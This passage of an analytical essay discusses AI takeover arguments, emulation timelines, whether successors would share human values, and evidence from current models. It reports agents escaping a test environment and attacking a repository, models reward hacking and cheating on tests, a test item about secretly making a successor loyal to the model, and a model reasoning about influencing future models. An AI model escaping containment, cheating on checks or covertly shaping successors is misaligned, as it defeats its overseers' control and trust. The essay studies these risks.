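Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a real takeover would happen. A beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. They also argue that humanity would get only one real chance to prevent a takeover, because safety methods that worked on systems too weak to take over might fail on the first one strong enough to do so.

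The argument gives a good reason why a long period of good behaviour might be poor evidence of safety, but it depends heavily on one system being able to beat everyone else, including other AIs. An intelligence explosion would make that more likely. If capabilities grew a thousandfold in a year, as in Davidson's most dramatic estimate, a company three months ahead would have a system more than five times as capable as its nearest rival's. At the present pace, the same lead would give it a much smaller advantage. Rival systems might then help people stop a takeover, though they might also cooperate with each other against humans.

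Telling the Future describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped undetected from a supposedly isolated test environment and together attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident supports part of the argument, because it is evidence that containment can fail and that AI agents can work together. It tells us much less about whether an AI would hide a plan for years, since the agents were trying to get a better score on a test and people found out what they had done.

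### What emulation is waiting for

Copied human minds could also arrive suddenly or gradually. Running them requires brain scans, a brain model and enough computing power, and the number of copies that can run at the start will depend on which of these comes last. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg likewise argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if AI software arrives long after hardware has become cheap, many copies can run at once, and an intelligence explosion is more likely to be fast.

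If enough computing power were the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, the first emulation might need a whole data centre and run more slowly than the person it came from. Others would follow as hardware got cheaper, and everyone could see their numbers grow. If the brain model came last, the hardware to run a large population of emulations would already exist.

All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 human emulations, by the estimate in the previous section. Suppose this capacity doubles every year and the chips' owners use all of it for emulation.

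| | Brain model ready in 2026 | Brain model ready in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that could run at once | 2,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Year in which copies could outnumber eight billion humans | 2048 | 2048 |
| Time from the first copy to that year | 22 years | 2 years |

The later model would not bring that year closer, but it would leave far less time to write laws for emulated people after the first one started running. The real jump would probably be smaller, because chip production might not keep doubling for twenty years and other AI would use some of the hardware.

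If scanning came last, the population could grow just as suddenly but would have little variety. Copies of the first person successfully scanned could fill every available computer while everyone else waited to be scanned. One person's decision to accept copying might then create a population larger than that of most countries, which is close to the condition Shulman described for superorganisms.

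At present, researchers lack brain data more than computing power, which makes a sudden start more likely. Each year that chip capacity grows while the brain models remain incomplete, the number of copies that could run on the first day increases. Emulated flies and mice would probably give some warning, but if AI were doing the research, the gap between emulating a mouse and emulating a human might be only a year or two.

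### A minority in thirteen months

Suppose one million digital minds double every month, the rate Hanson uses for the em economy. After thirteen months there would be 8.2 billion of them, roughly the number of humans now alive. Now suppose a human population of about eight billion halves every thirty years, as in the earlier example of one child per couple. After three centuries, 7.8 million people would be left.

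The two changes could happen in the same world. Digital minds could not keep doubling every month for long, because there would not be enough matter to run them, so in the table the doubling is assumed to stop after twenty months.

| Time from the start | Digital minds | Humans | Humans as a share of all minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 8 billion | 99.99% |
| 6 months | 64 million | 7.9 billion | 99% |
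| 13 months | 8.2 billion | 7.8 billion | 49% |
| 20 months | 1 trillion | 7.7 billion | 0.7% |
| 30 years | 1 trillion | 4 billion | 0.4% |
| 300 years | 1 trillion | 7.8 million | less than 0.001% |

In this transition, humanity's share of minds falls abruptly, but extinction comes very slowly. When humans become a minority, their population is still more than 97% of its original size, and no one needs to have died early. Three centuries later, there are still as many people as in a large city.

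The contrast would hold even if digital minds doubled every ten years instead of every month. They would then become the majority after about 97 years, with roughly 850 million humans still alive. But this assumes there is no violence. A takeover like the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear could make human extinction as abrupt as the rest of the transition.

The number of minds is also only a rough guide to power. Landowners have ruled much larger numbers of peasants. It is also not clear how to count AIs, since one model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Humans could lose control long before the thirteenth month if a few digital minds ran the banks and armies. They could also keep control for years afterwards if they owned the hardware and could switch it off.

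### When slowness helps

Slowing a change down helps if it gives people more time to notice a mistake and correct it before it becomes irreversible. In the table, the slow decline in human numbers leaves plenty of time to save the species. Even after 300 years, the remaining people could return to eight billion in another 300 by doubling every thirty years, but only if they still had the land and freedom to do so. If they lost control in the second year, the slow pace of the decline would not help them regain it.

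A fast sequence of AI models creates a similar problem. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. Suppose developers need six months to discover that a model has a harmful aim. They can find the fault before the next model arrives if new models come a year apart, but if new models come every two months, the faulty model will have helped build three successors, which may share the fault. Davidson told Transformer that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" during the period when the worst risks emerge.

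A slow transition is less useful when nobody can detect the mistake, such as a loss of consciousness that leaves behaviour unchanged. A slow change can also become harder to reverse, because the last people who could do a job by hand may retire before anyone discovers the problem. Gradual disempowerment could become permanent in this way, even if it took decades. A hidden, hostile AI could also use the extra time, so a delay would help people only if their ability to find its plans improved faster than its ability to hide them.

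How people use the extra time therefore matters as much as how much they get. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities, for example by repairing software that AI could break into. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies also needed to use the time to put serious preventative controls in place, which he thought were still missing.

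Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios. Nuclear power stations also run on chain reactions, and they can do so safely partly because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge late. The delay stretches changes in power from a fraction of a second to many seconds or minutes, which gives operators and control rods time to respond. A compulsory human review of each new model might similarly slow AI research enough for people to respond, even if machines did all the other work.

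Competition would pressure companies to skip that review. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that investors have already given Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. A company that skipped the review could overtake those that kept it. This is a good reason for Adler's other demand, that outsiders be able to verify the pace of every leading developer.

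## Would a successor civilisation share human values?

Reviewing each new AI model helps only if the reviewers know which values they want to find in it. Someone who hopes that successors will share human values might mean any of these things:

- The successors have the same aims as humans, such as friendship, knowledge and a long life.
- They revise their aims in the same way, so that people would recognise the reasons that change their minds.
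- They create a world that humans would endorse, whatever their motives.

The abolition of the British slave trade shows how a society's aims can change while its way of revising them stays the same. Few people in Britain objected to the trade in 1750, but Parliament abolished it in 1807, after campaigners had spent twenty years describing conditions on the ships. British aims changed through sympathy and argument, and people in 1750 were already capable of both.

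An outcome that humans would endorse does not require either kind of similarity, just as a baker who cares only about money still feeds the town. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested a rough test for such outcomes, based on a Neolithic hunter-gatherer who sees the modern world. The hunter-gatherer would find most of it incomprehensible, but would recognise families, love and beauty, and might still care what happened to it. They would find nothing to care about in a world of clean houses with nobody living in them.

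Shared aims don't guarantee a good outcome either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on otherness and control in the age of AGI, gives the example of two complete egoists, Bob and Sally. They have the same kind of aim but still conflict, because each wants good things for themselves. Likewise, an AI that perfectly copied human selfishness would want good things for itself.

### How much depends on the details

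Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that most possible successors would create nothing worth having. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge whether a change in their morals is an improvement.

Yudkowsky does not want the future to resemble the present. If things go well, he expects it to contain beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. But he thinks this attractive strangeness would come only from minds that valued it. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find one best experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not the real thing, might live among illusions. One that valued discovery but not experience might learn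 everything with nobody there to enjoy it, though he was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

This argument depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If a future's worth is the average of the scores, a future that lacks one ingredient can still be 90% as good as the best. If its worth is the product of the scores, the same future is worth nothing, and one that gets every ingredient 90% right is worth only about 35% of the best. Yudkowsky thinks that a few ingredients work like the multiplied scores, but says that not every loss would make the future worthless.

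Consciousness is a good candidate for an ingredient of this kind, since without it nobody would be there to benefit from the others. Boredom is a weaker candidate, because many people would not call a mind's life worthless even if it repeated one blissful afternoon for a billion years. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one that people spent inside pleasant illusions.

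Carlsmith also looks for a general reason why a slightly wrong aim should lead to disaster. Suppose that, across all possible worlds, a successor's ratings and a human's ratings have a correlation of ρ. In the simplest statistical model, a world that the successor rates u standard deviations above average will get an average human rating of

ρ × u.

If the successor's and the human's ratings of possible worlds have a correlation of 0.9, a world ten standard deviations above average for the successor is about nine above average for the human, which would be a wonderful result. A small difference in values leads to disaster only if the correlation breaks down among the extreme worlds that a very powerful mind could create. Correlations can break down, as when artificial sweeteners made it possible for food to taste sweet without being nourishing. Carlsmith thinks people who believe value is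 fragile need to say much more about when and why the correlation would fail.

Carlsmith adds that the argument also applies to humans. If any small difference in values ruined the future, most people would be a disaster for one another, and each person could trust only their present self. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and few people would. The argument is strongest when one mind has the power to remake everything. It is weaker where many minds have to bargain, because no single set of values gets pushed to its extreme and people with different values can each get some of what they want.

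### Whether intelligence brings good aims with it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent mind might therefore not see that making endless paperclips is pointless, though many people expect that it would. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A mind could use all of this skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

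Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. He replies that a mind could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

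The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that bad aims are likely. But it removes one reason for confidence, the hope that a clever enough successor would automatically be good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly modest lesson, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power.

Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. This looked more plausible in 2012 than it does now. Developers have since found that the easiest way to build a capable AI is to train it on vast amounts of human writing, and such a system learns a lot about human values before anyone gives it a goal.

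### Where human values came from

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the needs of living things. An organism has to keep taking in food and repairing itself, or it dies. Animals can't learn from mistakes that kill them, so those with internal warnings of danger left more descendants. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain, fear, affection and curiosity are later additions to the same system, and people are unaware of much of it.

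An AI has no such history. If its power supply fails, it stops, because it has no hunger to make it look for more. Heylighen concludes that AI has acquired preferences but no values of its own. If he is right, successors might lack the sources of human love and sympathy. But he stresses that they would also lack the sources of human greed and the urge to dominate, which evolved because animals competed for food and mates.

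This reassurance would not last if AIs had to compete to survive. A population of AIs that copied themselves and fought over hardware would be subject to natural selection, and Heylighen's own theory implies that it would then develop a drive to survive and acquire resources. Kindness would persist only if it helped them compete or hindered them very little. In Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, competition could also eliminate leisure or consciousness. Hanson welcomes such selection, but humans might not endorse a culture that is good at spreading.

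### What successors could inherit

Heylighen doesn't expect today's AI to have alien aims, because it learns from text that people wrote for other people. Writers usually recommend things their readers will find acceptable, so an AI that learns to continue their text learns values along with facts. If someone asks it to design a better paperclip factory, he says, it will not propose using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible next step.

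Heylighen also argues that a mind without values would be useless. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, too many for any computer to examine. Real life offers far more possibilities, so a mind needs some sense of what matters before it starts to think. He believes language models get theirs from humans, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

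AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned which chess positions were promising by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It had a very good sense of what mattered for winning at chess but no human values. An intelligent machine needs some way of ignoring what is irrelevant, but it could learn this from its own successes instead of from human books, so it would not necessarily acquire human values. Companies now train their models partly on human text and partly by rewarding success at tasks, so the models' values may depend on how the two kinds of training combine.

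Developers can also teach values deliberately. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. An earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. This looks like an attempt to teach Claude how to revise its aims as well as the aims themselves. When aims conflict, the constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other ethical aims, because current models may have flawed values. This precaution is sensible, and it shows that Anthropic does not assume its teaching has worked.

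Emulated minds would start out closest to human values, because each would begin with a particular human's motives. Bostrom warns that errors in the copying, or later improvements to the mind, could easily corrupt those motives. Much would also depend on whose brain was copied. An emulation of Stalin would have human values in the first sense, but few people would want to live in the world it created.

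Reasoning might also lead very different minds to the same moral conclusions, as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. Confucius and the Jewish sage Hillel, who lived centuries and thousands of miles apart, both taught a version of the golden rule. Heylighen adds that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. But Confucius and Hillel both had human feelings to reason from, so their agreement is weak evidence that minds without those feelings would agree too.

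Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, objects that reality corrects mistaken beliefs but not aims. A bridge will fall if its engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, but an engineer who wants ugly bridges can keep building them. Carlsmith thinks even humans might not agree after long reflection, and calls the hope that they would a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People with different moral theories agree that a doctor should cure a sick child, but if they could remake the universe, those who want to maximise happiness would fill it with bliss, while those who want only to prevent suffering might prefer it empty.

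Convergence is therefore the least dependable of these reasons for hope. It is clearer how culture and instruction would work, and developers can test whether they do.

### Drift among human and digital descendants

Hanson thinks critics hold digital minds to an unfair standard. In his Overcoming Bias post about enslaving digital minds, he points out that people teach their young children but let them change the culture once they grow up. Each generation's influence eventually overwhelms that of earlier ones. He sees no reason to deny digital descendants the same freedom, and he compares keeping them servile to slavery. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he does not think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other likely developments would.

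The usual reply is that biological descendants vary within a much narrower range. People invent every culture with human brains and emotions. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their minds seem to have been very different, but their brains were almost identical compared with what is possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) likewise places all biological minds in a small part of the range that AI could make possible.

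Hanson answered one reader who raised this point by saying that the human range was terrifying enough. Human cultures have indeed practised slavery, human sacrifice and genocide. But the people who did these things also loved their children and told jokes, and their descendants could come to be horrified by what they had done. A digital mind might lack the feelings that made this change possible. It would also be much easier to alter than a child is through schooling. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers made a version of Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one pattern of activity inside it.

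A successor civilisation that runs faster than ours could also lose human values sooner. If each generation kept 99% of the previous one's values and changed the rest at random, only 3.5% of the original values would remain after 333 generations. At 30 years to a generation, this would take humans about 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. Emulated minds running a thousand times faster would get there in ten years. People could watch it happen but would have little time to object.

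Hanson's comparison does show that keeping AI out of power would not preserve today's values forever. But drift can be harmful even if it is inevitable, just as murder is harmful even though everyone dies. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests learning how values drift before allowing much more of it. If civilisation might last a billion years, people can spend more than the next ten years on the problem. This argument works only if the wait can end, because a society that forbade all change could also make its mistakes permanent.

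Some successors' values might hardly change. Bostrom argues that an agent with definite final goals has a reason to protect them, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Such an agent would keep its values indefinitely, whether they were good or bad. Humans have often benefited from changing their values. Britain, for example, would have kept its slave trade if it had preserved its values of 1750.

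### Evidence from current models

Much of this dispute is about how artificial minds will behave, so evidence could help settle it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values.

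In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether what people write about AI changes how AI behaves. They compared four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

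The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the goals that the model's developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had written the invented documents to match only some of the questions, so that they could use the rest to test whether any effect spread.

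| What the model learned from | Bad choices on matching questions | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than chance. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions the documents did not cover. It also lasted through the kind of further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

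This is good evidence that machines can inherit values through culture, and that people can improve these values with little effort. What machines inherit includes everything people have written about machines taking over, from Butler's letter onwards. But after the further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because the earlier examples had made bad behaviour easier to correct. The experiment therefore does not show that frightening stories about AI make machines dangerous. The models also only chose between written answers, and a model that chooses well might act differently when it has a task to finish.

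Tests of cheating come closer to measuring conduct. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes a check without doing the work. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates for 25 scenarios, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

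Even the lowest rate could matter because agents meet such temptations many times a day, as Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities a day would cheat at least once on 55% of days. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the same model cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, and that the next most honest model cheated 39% of the time.

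Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules. All five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that the more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed how developers had trained the models. Five models are too few to prove much, but the result is what we would expect from Bostrom's thesis, since the more capable models were not more honest.

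In the same tests, AISI asked models about their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may honestly have misunderstood the rules. Others may have understood them and broken them anyway, as people often do, so a model's ability to explain right and wrong is not enough to show what it will do. This complicates a more hopeful argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. It adds that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the kind that could cause a catastrophe.

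In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers created 8,993 tasks and trained a model to cheat on those where cheating did little harm. The training also made it cheat much more often on tasks where cheating did serious harm. Together with the results of Tice and colleagues, this suggests that models learn broad tendencies, both good and bad, from narrow examples.

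There are also early signs that a model might try to influence its successors. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that one model had occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training would shape future models.

### From today's models to distant successors

The large differences between companies' models suggest that training strongly affects how AI behaves. This is evidence against the views that AI will inevitably have alien aims and that it will automatically absorb good ones. It also gives people a reason to care most about the first successors, because if AIs design later AIs, both the faults and the virtues of the early ones could spread.

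The evidence about minds many generations away is much weaker. If a model behaved well in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. More tests would lower that figure, but only for situations like those tested. Nobody can safely test what a model would do if it could take control of the world and knew that no one could stop it. Good behaviour in other tests is poor evidence of what it would do then, just as a person's conduct as an employee is poor evidence of how they would rule as a dictator.

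Today's models also operate in conditions that are unusually favourable to human values. Companies want customers to like their models, engineers can retrain them, and a model that behaves badly enough may be withdrawn from sale. A distant successor might have no customers or engineers. Its values would then depend on what it did with the values it inherited and on what competition rewarded, and neither influence has had time to show its effects.

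### Minds that share our values and still replace us

The psychologist Lucius Caviola describes how humans could be displaced even by minds with exactly the same values, though he is very unsure how likely this is. He distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve people from those that want to run their own lives. Companies might create the second kind because customers want digital friends who seem authentic. Customers might also want to upload themselves or bring back a dead relative, and a convincing copy of a person would probably object to being owned.

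People might come to see artificial minds as conscious and give them rights, or a court might decide that existing law already protects them. These minds could then own companies, vote and multiply. None of this would require a rebellion, and the humans who granted the rights might be acting on their best principles.

The danger arises because digital minds might need much less power than humans. Suppose a comfortable human life takes 10 kilowatts, including food, heating and transport, while an equally happy digital life takes 20 watts, about as much as a brain uses. The power that supports one human could then support 500 digital people. A digital mind that wanted as many good lives as possible might regard biological humans as a waste of resources. Humans can reach much the same conclusion, as Shiller did.

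At present, supporting a human takes far less energy than running an emulation would. An emulation on 20,000 AI chips of 700 watts each would use 14 megawatts, enough for 1,400 people by the same assumption. It would have to become 700,000 times more efficient to run on 20 watts. Caviola's argument therefore applies to a later stage, when better hardware lets digital people run on much less energy.

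To make the reasoning feel less alien, he imagines a group of humans who could live well only if others spent a trillion dollars on them. He thinks other people might, in some circumstances, choose to phase the group out humanely. The example is only partly convincing. Many people might refuse to pay that much, but deciding that the group should cease to exist is a different choice, and one that would strike many people as monstrous. Digital minds with human values might feel the same.

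Caviola lists other human values that could protect us. Digital minds might look after humans as people look after their grandparents, preserve them as an interesting species, or respect their property because the law requires it. They might also govern themselves elsewhere and leave humans in charge of Earth. Caviola suggests that they might keep humans if doing so took less than 0.00001% of their resources. Once they had spread into space, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be a far smaller share of their resources than that. The dangerous period would come earlier, while humans and digital minds depended on the same land and power stations.

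A successor that inherited human loyalty would not necessarily protect humans. Panickssery prefers her own kind to strangers, even better ones, and a digital mind with the same preference might prefer digital minds. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things would be more useful to humans, because it would give any mind that held it, digital or biological, a reason to keep them. Developers who want to protect humans would therefore have to decide which human values to pass on, since some could lead a successor to replace humans.

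Bostrom's account of stable goals suggests one more form of protection. He notes that an agent might change its own goals to gain others' trust, by making promise-keeping a goal in itself and letting them verify the change. Humans could ask successors for this kind of commitment before granting them power. They would need to understand an artificial mind well enough to verify the commitment, and they would have to ask while the successors still needed something from them.
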